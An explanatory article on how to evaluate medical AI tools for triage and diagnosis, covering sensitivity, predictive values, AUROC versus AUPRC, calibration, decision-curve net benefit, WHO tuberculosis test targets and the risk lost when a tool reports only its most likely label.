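# Performance Metrics for Medical AI in Triage and Diagnosis, and How Clinicians Read Numbers and Colours

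## What triage and diagnosis ask of a medical AI tool

Performance metrics for medical AI measure how well a program works over many patients. Regulators, hospital buyers and researchers use them to judge software that reads scans, heart traces and patient records. This software does two broad jobs, triage and diagnosis. Triage means sorting patients or images by urgency, so that staff know whom to see first or examine further. Diagnosis means deciding which condition a patient has, usually as the basis for treatment. Different mistakes matter in each job, so a figure that is good for a triage tool may be bad for a diagnostic one.

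Scott (2025) describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) and gives each image an abnormality score, for instance from 0 to 100. Users choose a threshold, and people who score above it should go on to a laboratory test for the bacterium. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) recommends that such software may be used in place of human readers in screening and triage of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence.

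Two clinics could use the same software for different purposes. In the first, a flagged X-ray moves to the top of the radiologist's pile. In the second, which has no laboratory within reach, a doctor starts a patient on months of antibiotics based on the flag, a use that goes beyond WHO's recommendation.

When there is a false alarm in the radiologist's pile, the radiologist spends a few minutes early on a normal film, and the films behind it wait a little longer. When there is a miss, the film stays in its usual place and somebody reads it later than they should have. After a false alarm in the treating clinic, a person without TB is put on drugs with side effects, and the doctor may stop looking for the real cause of the cough. After a miss, someone with an infectious disease goes home untreated, unless another test catches it.

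A triage miss is mild only if the film stays in the queue to be read. US device rules in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) define triage software for scans as software that does not remove cases from the reading queue. Its makers must show effective triage, such as a shorter time to review, while makers of diagnostic software must show diagnostic accuracy. In mass TB screening, a negative result often ends the examination, so a triage miss can do as much harm as a diagnostic one.

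### Where a test stands in the care pathway

Doctors had to consider what triage and diagnosis require of a tool long before medical AI was available. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) sorts new medical tests into three roles based on their position relative to existing tests: triage, replacement and add-on.

Patients take a triage test before the existing test, and only those with a particular result go on to the second. For example, under the Ottawa ankle rules, a simple decision aid for suspected fractures, patients who test negative skip the X-ray. A triage test can be less accurate than the existing test and still be useful because it is simple or cheap. Its users need to know how many patients with the disease it misses and how many later tests it avoids. Researchers can find this out by checking the true condition only of patients who were negative on the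 triage test and positive on the existing one.

A replacement test is used instead of an existing one. For example, MRI replaced myelography (X-rays of the spinal canal after a dye injection) for spinal cord injuries. Researchers have to compare both tests against the same reference standard, preferably in the same patients. An add-on test is used after the existing tests, often in a subgroup of patients. For example, hospitals may reserve expensive PET scans for cancer patients in whom ultrasound and CT found no distant spread.

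Under WHO's recommendation, the X-ray software has two of these roles, replacing the human reader and serving as a triage test for the laboratory. Other AI schemes fit these roles less well. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* simulates a workflow in which an AI model and a clinician each assess an ovarian lesion, and an expert decides only when they disagree.

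A test's role determines which patients receive it. Clinicians give a triage test to everyone at the start of the pathway, but an add-on test only to people whose diagnosis is still uncertain after earlier tests. Bossuyt and colleagues therefore want researchers to evaluate triage tests at the beginning of the pathway, not in patients who have already tested negative on another test. In TB, diagnostic tests mostly serve people who are ill and seeking care, whereas screening reaches largely healthy communities. About half of the TB that national surveys find in these communities is in people who report no symptoms, according to WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). A buyer cannot assume that a test performs equally well in both groups, because its accuracy typically varies with the setting and with how people use it, as Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues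 (2019) point out in *Targeted test evaluation*.

### The basic measures, counted through 10,000 patients

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 tested patients have a serious condition. The prevalence, or share of tested patients who have the condition, is 2%. Tool A flags many patients, tool B flags few, and a third tool flags no one.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition, flagged | 190 | 120 | 0 |
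| With the condition, missed | 10 | 80 | 200 |
| Without the condition, flagged (false alarms) | 1,960 | 98 | 0 |
| Without the condition, unflagged | 7,840 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 8.8% | 55% | no one flagged |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 80.3% | 98.2% | 98% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, 190 of 200 for tool A. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 7,840 of 9,800. Both measures group patients by whether they have the condition, which nobody knows when the result comes in. The predictive values group patients by the result instead. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, 190 of 2,150 for tool A. Negative predictive value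 (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, 7,840 of 7,850. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider PPV and NPV more clinically relevant for this reason.

Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly. Tool B scores well above tool A on accuracy, but so does a tool that never flags anyone. Tool B makes 178 mistakes, while the tool that never flags anyone makes 200, all of them missed patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that the rarer the condition, the easier it is to outscore a real model by calling everyone low risk.

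For ordering a reading queue, tool A is much the better of the two. It moves about a fifth of the scans to the front, and 190 of the 200 patients who matter are among them, while tool B leaves 80 of them waiting. As grounds for treatment, tool A is hopeless, since doctors would treat about ten people without the condition for each one who has it. Tool B would still have them treat 98 people needlessly to reach 120, which might be tolerable for a mild drug and intolerable for an operation. (Net benefit, a measure from decision theory, puts that difference in harm into the sum.)

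A good triage tool can have far lower accuracy than tool A. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and 30% specificity. It would spare 30% of the people without the condition further testing and miss one in a thousand of those with it. Its accuracy among the 10,000 patients here would be about 31%.

Accuracy and PPV also depend on prevalence. Suppose half of the 10,000 patients had the condition, and both tools kept their sensitivity and specificity. Tool A's accuracy would rise to 87.5% and tool B's would fall to 79.5%. Tool A becomes the more accurate of the two once prevalence passes about 35%. Its PPV would rise even more, from 8.8% to 83%.

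Van Calster and colleagues examined the results of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. With the threshold at 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly. Its sensitivity was 95% and its accuracy 79%, nearly the same as tool A's, and its specificity was lower, at 64%. Yet 72% of the women it flagged had cancer, compared with 8.8% of the patients tool A flagged, because cancer was so common in the group.

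A triage test also raises the prevalence of the condition among the patients who go on to the next test. Of the 2,150 patients whom tool A passes on, 8.8% have the condition, compared with 2% of all patients. If only these patients then had a separate test with tool B's sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 134, of whom 114 would have the condition, a PPV of 85%. This assumes the second test works as well in this preselected group as it did in all patients, which researchers would have to check. The rise in prevalence is the main reason a tool with a low PPV can still be a good first step.

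WHO's targets for TB tests differ by the test's role. A screening test used alone before diagnostic testing should have at least 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If a second screening test follows, the minimum specificity drops to 60%. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for tests used to start treatment the same day, the expert group would accept only a specificity above 98%, but a sensitivity as low as 65% if the test needs neither an instrument nor sputum.

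WHO's target profiles for TB tests mostly follow the usual rule of high sensitivity when ruling disease out early and high specificity when a positive result leads to treatment. The exception is a third screening profile, with only 60% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Such a test would be worth having if it were cheap and could reach people whom existing screening tools do not reach, because hardly any of their TB would be found otherwise.

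### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

Tools A and B could be the same program set to two different thresholds. *A buyer's guide to artificial intelligence in health and care*, which advises on purchases for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), explains in its chapter *Does this product perform in line with the manufacturer’s claims* that many models produce a probability between 0 and 1, which a threshold turns into a yes or a no. With a low threshold, the program would flag many cases, as tool A does, and with a high one it would flag few, as tool B does. The same software could sort the queue in one department and support treatment decisions in another, so a single accuracy figure in a brochure would be wrong for at least one of them.

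The NHS chapter recommends the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) as a helpful summary because it does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. In the example, matching each of the 200 patients who have the condition with each of the 9,800 who don't makes 1.96 million pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs that the program ranks correctly. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

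AUROC is a fair measure of how well a program ranks patients by risk. Because it leaves out the threshold, it can't establish whether the program suits a given use, and Van Calster and colleagues say there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. AUROC also doesn't depend on the size of the estimates. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would get an estimate below 1%.

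Calibration is how closely risk estimates match the rates at which the event then occurs. Of 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about ten should have the condition. ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91 in the 894 women, but the number with cancer was 23% higher than its estimates predicted. Conversely, a program that gave all 10,000 patients in the example a risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank them. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) makes this point about any model that reports the prevalence as every patient's risk. Poor calibration is acceptable in a reading queue if the order is right, but a surgeon who operates when the risk is above 10% needs estimates that are accurate around that threshold.

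### The tool's number and the patient's number

Performance figures such as sensitivity, PPV and AUROC describe a tool's results over many patients, while a risk estimate is the probability the tool gives for one patient. The two are easy to confuse. A doctor who has read that tool A is "95% sensitive" may feel 95% sure when it flags a patient. Knowing nothing else about the patient, the doctor should put the chance that the patient has the condition at 8.8%. The tool's own risk estimate for that patient might be 3% or 60%, since both could be above the threshold and the flag looks the same either way.

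Whether clinicians do better with numbers or colours can therefore be a question about one patient's result or about the model's overall performance. *Multimodal Attention-based Deep Learning for Emergency Triage with Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a model that places each emergency patient in a red, yellow or green zone, with an average accuracy of 80.19%. The colour is meant for the nurse seeing the patient, while the percentage helps someone decide whether to trust the model at all. The percentage is not the chance that a particular patient placed in yellow belongs there.

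A hospital could also do the reverse, with its purchasing committee marking every tool with a sensitivity above 90% in green while its wards see "risk 7%" beside a patient's name. Colouring a performance figure requires deciding beforehand what the tool is for, because tool A would be green for sensitivity and red for PPV. Colouring a risk estimate instead requires the hospital to set one or more thresholds for everyone who looks at the screen. The FDA's *Product Classification*, the US regulator's device database, defines triage software for scans as giving no information from the image analysis beyond triage and notification, which would seem to rule out a risk estimate, whether as a number or a colour.

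The readers also differ. A committee choosing software has weeks and can ask a statistician, while a triage nurse may have seconds. If an experiment found that nurses act faster when a patient is marked red than when the screen shows "risk 31%", that would not be evidence that a committee should use colour-coded ratings to choose software.

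## Decision theory: the cost of each error sets the measure

A hospital choosing between tools A and B has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more patient with the condition. This depends on what happens to people after they are flagged, so the tools' results can't settle it. Decision theory expresses the judgement as a decision threshold, the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile.

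### From harm and benefit to a threshold

The usual derivation goes back to a model that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, start from its four possible outcomes, since a patient may have the disease or not and the doctor may treat or not. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. Call the utilities U1 (diseased and treated), U2 (healthy and treated), U3 (diseased and untreated) and U4 (healthy and untreated). If the probability of disease is p, the expected utilities are:

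- treating: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- not treating: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

The benefit B is what treatment gains for someone who has the disease, U1 − U3. The harm H is what it costs someone who doesn't, U4 − U2. Treating and not treating come out equal when p × B = (1 − p) × H. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 100. A patient with the disease scores 80 with treatment and 35 without it, a benefit of 45. A healthy patient scores 100 if left alone and 95 after needless treatment, a harm of 5. The benefit is nine times the harm, so the threshold for treatment is a 10% risk of disease. If ten patients at that risk are treated, on average one has the disease and gains 45, while the other nine lose 5 each, also 45 in total. A doctor who treats at 10% therefore accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive.

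Gynaecologists often use that threshold with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, to choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Drawing on discussions with clinicians from different countries, Van Calster and colleagues put the range of reasonable thresholds at 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold allows 19 false alarms per true positive, while a 40% threshold allows three false alarms for every two true positives. The clinicians could have agreed on the facts and still weighed an unnecessary operation differently.

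Doctors who can order another test have a third option besides treating and waiting. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for this case in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. The doctor does nothing below the "testing threshold", treats at once above the "test-treatment threshold", and tests and follows the result in between.

The two thresholds can be very far apart, even for the same disease and treatment. Suppose the treatment is worth giving at a risk of 50% or more, and a free, harmless test has tool B's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 99%. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 60, so a patient who starts below 1.6% would still be under 50% after a positive result, and there is no point in testing. A negative result multiplies the odds by about 0.4, so a patient who starts above 71% would stay over 50% whatever the test showed. An AI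 tool that picks patients for this test should therefore flag them from a risk of about 2%, while one that picks patients directly for treatment should flag them only from 50%.

A test that cannot move any patient's probability of disease across a decision threshold is useless for that decision, however accurate it is. In an example from a National Academies Press book, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who treats at a probability of 50% or higher would treat the patient after either result.

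The formula for p assumes that the probability of disease and the badness of its consequences are separate quantities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the clot is then counted twice. They instead assume the patient has the underlying condition and calculate how high the risk of the event must be to justify treatment. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a blood thinner caused serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevented 80% of clots, the threshold would be 2.5%, or 5% for a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot. A hospital should not use a threshold calculated for "has the disease" with a model that predicts "will have a clot".

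### Net benefit for tools A and B

In 2006 Vickers and Elkin put the threshold to a new use in *Decision curve analysis*. They reasoned that the risk at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs a false alarm against a miss. The same weight can then score a model over a whole group of patients:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives (false alarms), N the number of patients and p the decision threshold. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls the fraction p/(1 − p) an exchange rate. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel one true positive.

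Suppose the 10,000 patients of the earlier example are waiting for a second look, and the hospital accepts up to 49 false alarms per true positive, a threshold of 2%. Tool A has 190 true positives and 1,960 false alarms. The false alarms cancel 1,960/49 = 40 true positives, which leaves a net benefit of 150 per 10,000, or 0.015. Tool B has 120 true positives and 98 false alarms, which cancel 2 true positives and leave a net benefit of 118 per 10,000, or about 0.012. By this measure, Tool A is as good as a tool that found 150 of the 200 patients with the condition and raised no false alarms.

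| Threshold | False alarms accepted per true positive | Tool A | Tool B | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.009 | 0.011 | −0.032 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.003 | 0.011 | −0.089 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.177 | 0.002 | −0.960 |

The ranking of the two tools reverses at a threshold near 3.6%. Tool A finds 70 more patients than tool B but raises 1,862 more false alarms, or 26.6 for each extra patient. A hospital that would accept 27 false alarms per extra patient should choose A, and one that would accept at most 26 should choose B. Tool B has the higher accuracy in every row because accuracy does not depend on the threshold.

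*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* compares each model with two defaults, treating everyone and treating no one. Treating no one always scores zero. Tool A scores below zero once the threshold passes its PPV of 8.8%, and tool B does so once the threshold passes its PPV of 55%. Acting on any tool's flags does more good than harm only while its PPV is above the threshold. If the threshold were below about 0.13%, the hospital would do better to examine all 10,000 people than to rely on tool A.

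A decision curve plots this table, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and one line for each tool and each default. Readers look only at the range of thresholds that clinicians consider reasonable. If a model gives risk estimates, the patients it flags also change with the threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues explain that the formula's weights account for misses and correctly unflagged patients, although neither appears as a separate term. The benefit of a true positive is measured relative to a miss, and the harm of a false alarm relative to correctly leaving a patient unflagged. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) separates the net benefit for treated patients from that for untreated patients. The net benefit for untreated patients is true negatives minus weighted misses. At the 2% threshold, this is 0.735 for tool A and 0.578 for tool B, which ranks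 the tools in the same order as the net benefit for treated patients, though on a different scale.

### Accuracy, F1 and the test of properness

Ranking tools by accuracy assumes that a false alarm is exactly as bad as a miss, because accuracy equals the net benefit at a 50% threshold plus the share of patients without the condition. This gives −0.177 + 0.98 = 0.803 for tool A and 0.002 + 0.98 = 0.982 for tool B.

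Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, derive the same result in terms of costs and cite prostate cancer screening as a case where the assumption is absurd. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, where more than half of the papers used it, while AUROC was most common at the health conference.

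Using the Youden index, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, implicitly sets a different threshold, equal to the prevalence, here 2%. The index is 0.75 for tool A and 0.59 for tool B, and multiplying these figures by the prevalence gives the tools' net benefits at 2%. A researcher who picks the cut-off with the highest Youden index is therefore making a judgement about harm without consulting any doctor.

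Van Calster and colleagues turned this kind of objection into a general test. The journal version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025 and assesses 32 measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Second, it should have a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance alone or weighing the costs of errors correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only the F1 score meets neither.

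A simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows what goes wrong with an improper measure. They created 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, in which they knew every patient's true risk. About 30% of the patients had the event, and the decision threshold was 10%. They then distorted the correct model in several ways, including one that pushed every risk below 50% towards 0% and every other risk towards 100%.

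At the 10% threshold, the correct model had an accuracy of 41% and a net benefit of 0.231, while the distorted one had an accuracy of 74% and a net benefit of 0.096. Flagging everybody would have given a net benefit of about 0.227, so the distorted model was much worse than having no model, despite its higher accuracy. The correct model had lower accuracy because it flagged many people with modest risks, as it should at a 10% threshold, and accuracy counts each resulting false alarm as a full error.

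Something similar happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's risk estimates, which had been too low for the 894 women. The correction moved more women above the 10% threshold. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, but net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. The corrected model found about 13 more cancers and raised about 105 more false alarms, or about eight per extra cancer, just inside the limit of nine. A buyer who looked at accuracy would have thought the correction had made the model much worse.

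The ADNEX example also shows that a high net benefit can come mostly from prevalence. Nearly half of these women had cancer, so giving all of them advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.428. The original model's net benefit was about 0.015 higher.

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where FN is the number of misses. Researchers often use it when a condition is rare, because a tool that flags no one gets an F1 of zero despite its high accuracy. But the formula leaves out true negatives, and its weights for misses and false alarms are fixed whatever the decision. Tool B therefore has a higher F1 than tool A (0.57 against 0.16) even for the reading queue, where tool A is the better choice. Accuracy is a proper measure only when the decision threshold is 50%, and F1 only when the threshold equals the prevalence, and clinical thresholds rarely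 match either value.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend four items for every report on a model:

- AUROC
- a calibration plot, which compares risk estimates with the rates that followed
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the risk estimates for patients with and without the event

They allow sensitivity and specificity, or PPV and NPV, as extra description if both members of the pair appear.

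AUROC and calibration can favour different models, so reporting only those two is not enough to choose between them. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* cites a comparison of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model had a higher AUROC than its rival (0.67 against 0.61), but its risk estimates were somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist could choose between the two by comparing their net benefits at the level of risk that would justify a biopsy.

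### AUROC or the precision-recall curve when a condition is rare

Many machine learning researchers would object to the first item on the list because they think AUROC makes a model look better than it is when few patients have the condition. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) and shows how PPV falls as a lower threshold raises sensitivity. For example, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects its final classifier by AUPRC because many abnormalities are rare.

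Tools A and B show the appeal of the precision-recall curve. If they are the same program at two settings, its AUROC is about 0.93. That sounds excellent, but most of tool A's flags are false alarms, which the curve shows. The curve also changes with prevalence, as PPV does, while AUROC stays the same as long as sensitivity and specificity do.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that a condition's rarity is the wrong reason for choosing between the two measures. The measures differ in how they weight mistakes at different heights in the ranking. For example, suppose ten patients are ranked from highest to lowest risk score, and the two who are ill are second and sixth. The AUROC is 0.69 and the AUPRC, calculated as average precision, is 0.42. Swapping the first and second patients, or the fifth and sixth, moves one ill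 patient up one place and raises the AUROC to 0.75. The AUPRC rises to 0.67 with the first swap, but only to 0.45 with the second.

In triage, if the main danger is missing an ill patient, the most important mistakes are ill patients ranked so far down the list that they fall below even a low threshold. AUPRC gives these mistakes the least weight. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, and AUPRC for tasks such as choosing a few drug molecules for expensive tests, where a false positive near the top wastes money. By their reasoning, diagnostic software that triggers a risky treatment is closer to the drug example than to screening.

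McDermott and colleagues also found that selecting models by AUPRC can be unfair to groups with lower prevalence. In simulated data with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other of 1%, selecting improvements by AUPRC mostly helped the 5% group. In the more realistic version, the ranking got worse for the 1% group. On four real datasets, results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and the effect grew as the gap widened. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that preferred AUPRC because positive cases were rare, 167 of them without any citation.

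Van Calster and colleagues prefer AUROC to AUPRC. They argue that people who switch to AUPRC because a disease is rare confuse its rarity, which is a fact about the population, with the cost of an error, which depends on the decision. But Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, call it misleading to evaluate models on the whole AUROC, because it includes thresholds that no clinician would use. They want models evaluated on the average net benefit or a partial AUROC, within a clinically sensible range of thresholds.

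Flores and colleagues, building on work by the statistician David Hand, show that the AUROC of a calibrated model is an average over many thresholds, and that the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. Two models compared by AUROC may therefore be judged under different assumptions about how harmful a miss is. Flores and colleagues propose using a version of the Brier score (the average squared error of the risk estimates) that averages only over plausible thresholds, such as 5% to 20%.

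The proof by McDermott and colleagues refutes the claim that a condition's rarity alone is a reason to prefer AUPRC. A hospital that knows its threshold can use net benefit at that threshold and leave the choice between AUROC and AUPRC to developers, who have to compare models before they know which thresholds will be used.

### Fixed targets: the case of tuberculosis

WHO's target product profiles for TB tests set minimum sensitivity and specificity for developers to aim for. The 2014 profiles already set different targets for triage and diagnosis. According to *Discovery and Validation of a Six-Marker Serum Protein Signature*, a triage test needed 90–95% sensitivity and 70–80% specificity, and a stand-alone or confirmatory test needed 98% specificity. The blood test in that study reached 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so it met the triage target but not the diagnostic one.

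The current profiles come from two documents. One covers screening tests (WHO has replaced the word "triage" with "screening"), and the other covers diagnostic tests near the patient.

| Type of TB test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, used alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| Screening, with a second screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
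| Screening, for people out of reach of existing tools | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |
| Diagnosis, for same-day treatment | 65–90% / above 98% | at least 95% / above 98% |

Van Calster and colleagues do not discuss TB, but they reject the reasoning behind such minimums when they criticise AUROCs that cover only part of the curve. They argue that requiring 90% sensitivity, in order to find 90% of cancers, has no basis in decision analysis because it can imply very different decision thresholds, depending on specificity and prevalence.

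A test with exactly 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity produces two false positives for every true positive where 10% of people have TB, 22 where 1% have it, and 89 where 0.25% do. A programme might accept two false positives per true positive but not 89, although the test meets WHO's minimum in all three settings.

A minimum can also exclude the better test. Suppose a second test has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB. The second test finds 85 of them with 495 false alarms, but falls short of the sensitivity target. The approved test finds 90 with 1,980 false alarms. Finding each of the five extra patients therefore takes 297 more confirmatory tests. At $8 a test, WHO's limit on reagent costs for a simple laboratory assay, that is about $2,400 per extra patient. Some programmes would pay this for an infectious and deadly disease.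 Others could find more patients by spending the money on screening another village, but they cannot choose the second test under the minimum.

WHO based its screening figures on modelling of how accurate a test would need to be for the whole pathway, from screening to diagnosis, to detect at least 60% of the TB in a population. For the 60%/98% test, it accepted detection of only 50%. The modellers also required that about 5% of the people sent on for diagnosis have TB, because the diagnostic tests had been evaluated at roughly that prevalence. The minimum figures are meant for populations with a TB prevalence of 1% or higher, and the optimal figures for those with a prevalence of 0.25% or higher. At a prevalence of 0.1%, no hypothetical test met both requirements.

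The 5% rule works much like a decision threshold, since it allows about 19 false alarms per true positive. At 1% prevalence, the minimum for a single test gives a PPV of 4.3%, slightly below the required 5%. The model uses a 60% detection target instead of explicitly weighing a missed case against a needless referral.

For diagnostic tests, Kohli and colleagues describe a model that trades accuracy against access, and the minimum sensitivity depends on the type of test. It is 90% for a laboratory test on sputum, 80% for an instrument-free sputum test, and 65% for an instrument-free test on a sample that is easier to collect, such as a swab. A laboratory test with 90% sensitivity that reached 50 of every 100 people with TB would find 45. A swab test with 65% sensitivity that reached 70 would find slightly more. The expert group decided beforehand to require specificity above 98%, rather than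 deriving it from the model.

That figure also depends on who gets the test. With 65% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the PPV is 63% in a screened group where 5% have TB, the prevalence WHO wants after screening. In an unscreened population where 1% have TB, the PPV is 25%. A doctor who treats when the risk is at least 50% should treat after a positive result in the screened group, but order another test in the unscreened one.

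WHO calls its criteria "indicative rather than absolute" and expects manufacturers to make trade-offs. A fixed minimum is defensible as a goal for a company that cannot know every clinic where its test will be used. But a buyer knows the local prevalence and what a confirmatory test costs, and has no good reason to reject a test for falling a few points short of 90% before working out its net benefit.

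### When staff cannot act on every flag

Net benefit has its own weakness in triage, because the formula adds up patients as if each decision were independent. Giving one person the last intensive care bed stops the next from getting one, whereas giving one person a tablet does not. Flores and colleagues separate independent decisions from those with a fixed quota, where staff can act on at most K flags.

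Suppose the hospital can give only 218 of its 10,000 patients an early second look. Tool B flags 218 people, 120 of whom have the condition. Tool A flags 2,150. If tool A gives only a yes or no, staff have to pick 218 of these people at random and will find about 19 with the condition. At the 2% threshold, where tool A was ahead, its net benefit falls from 150 per 10,000 to about 15, compared with 118 for tool B. The hospital would need capacity for roughly 1,700 early looks for tool A to be the better choice again.

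The result changes if tool A shows its scores as well as its flags. Staff could then start with the highest-scoring patients and stop when time runs out. If A and B are the same program at two settings, the top 218 patients on A's list are the ones B would have flagged. Limited capacity in effect raises the threshold from the risk at which a second look is worthwhile to the risk of the last patient staff have time to review.

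Flores and colleagues show that when the quota is known, net benefit ranks models in the same order as two simpler measures: the share of the K chosen patients who have the condition, and the share of all patients with the condition who are among the K. When the quota varies from day to day, they consider AUROC a reasonable summary because it reflects a mixture of cut-offs. A busy emergency department, where capacity changes by the hour, is therefore one setting where decision theory supports using AUROC. McDermott and colleagues also favour AUROC when scarce care is shared between groups with different prevalence, because choosing a model by AUPRC could favour the group with more disease.

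Scarcity also makes the harm of a false alarm hard to quantify. The first unnecessary early read of the day may take three minutes of a radiologist's time, while the two-hundredth, on a day when the list is already full, may delay a patient with a brain bleed. The exchange rate p/(1 − p) gives both the same weight, and replacing it with a realistic estimate of harm requires knowing how long the other patients wait.

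## What is lost when a risk becomes a label or a colour

A clinician needs to know the patient's risk to apply a decision threshold. Many tools show something simpler, such as the most likely diagnosis or a red, amber or green mark. These outputs omit some information that matters to the decision, and the effect of this loss can be calculated even if clinicians read the display perfectly.

### The right diagnosis with the wrong risk

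Suppose a tool assesses a patient with chest pain. It puts the probability of a strained muscle at 70%, of a blood clot in the lung at 20%, and of a torn aorta (the main artery from the heart) at 10%. Each cause carries its own risk of death within a month. These invented figures work out as follows for 1,000 such patients:

| Cause | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strained muscle | 700 | 0.1% | 0.7 |
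| Clot in the lung | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Torn aorta | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 4.7% | 46.7 |

The patient's risk of death is 4.7%. If the tool reports only "muscle strain", it will be right for 700 of the 1,000 patients, more often than with any other single answer. But a doctor who looks up the risk for a muscle strain will find 0.1%. If the threshold for further tests is 2%, the doctor will send the patient home.

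Humpherys and Jones, a mathematician and a physician, build their argument on cases like this. They call it "hardening" when a tool replaces a set of probabilities with the most likely label. The alternative is to carry the probabilities forward into what they call the propagated risk:

propagated risk = q1 × r1 + q2 × r2 + … + qn × rn

Each q is the probability the tool assigns to a diagnosis, and each r is the risk among patients who really have that diagnosis. Hardening keeps only the r of the most likely diagnosis. For each of the other diagnoses, the error grows by its probability times how much its risk exceeds that of the most likely one. Here the clot adds 1.6 percentage points and the torn aorta adds 3.0, although the torn aorta is the least likely of the three.

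Hardening discards information. A second patient, with a 70% chance of a strain and a 30% chance of harmless indigestion, would get the same label with the same confidence, even though this patient's risk is about 0.1%. Hardening also attaches the wrong risk to the label. The patients whom the tool labels "strain" include some with clots and tears, so as a group they die more often than patients who really have a strain.

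If half of the labelled patients were like the first and half like the second, 2.4% of them would die. A hospital could learn this from follow-up and use 2.4% instead of 0.1%. The average would then be correct, but the figure would still be half the true risk for one group and 24 times the true risk for the other. Humpherys and Jones prove that the extra squared error from using the label is exactly the sum of two parts, the error in the average, which follow-up can remove, and the error from giving both groups the same figure, which no system working from the label alone can remove. The two parts are equal in this example.

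Hardening can change the risk by at most the probability left for the other diagnoses times the largest difference in risk. Here that is 30% of 29.9 points, or about 9 points. The label does no harm if its risk is further than that from the threshold, because the full list would lead to the same decision. A doctor with a threshold of 10% would hold off either way, but one with a threshold of 2% can't rely on the label.

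A tool can also shorten its list safely if it reports how much probability it has left out. Suppose the doctor sees "strain 70%, other causes 30%" and knows that the other causes carry risks of 8% to 30%. The patient's risk must then be between 2.5% and 9.1%, which justifies tests at a 2% threshold. Humpherys and Jones apply the same reasoning to health insurers. In their example, an insurer pays for a scan if the risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2%. The patient's risk is 5.57%, but the insurer refuses because the request includes only the code for acid reflux, the most likely diagnosis.

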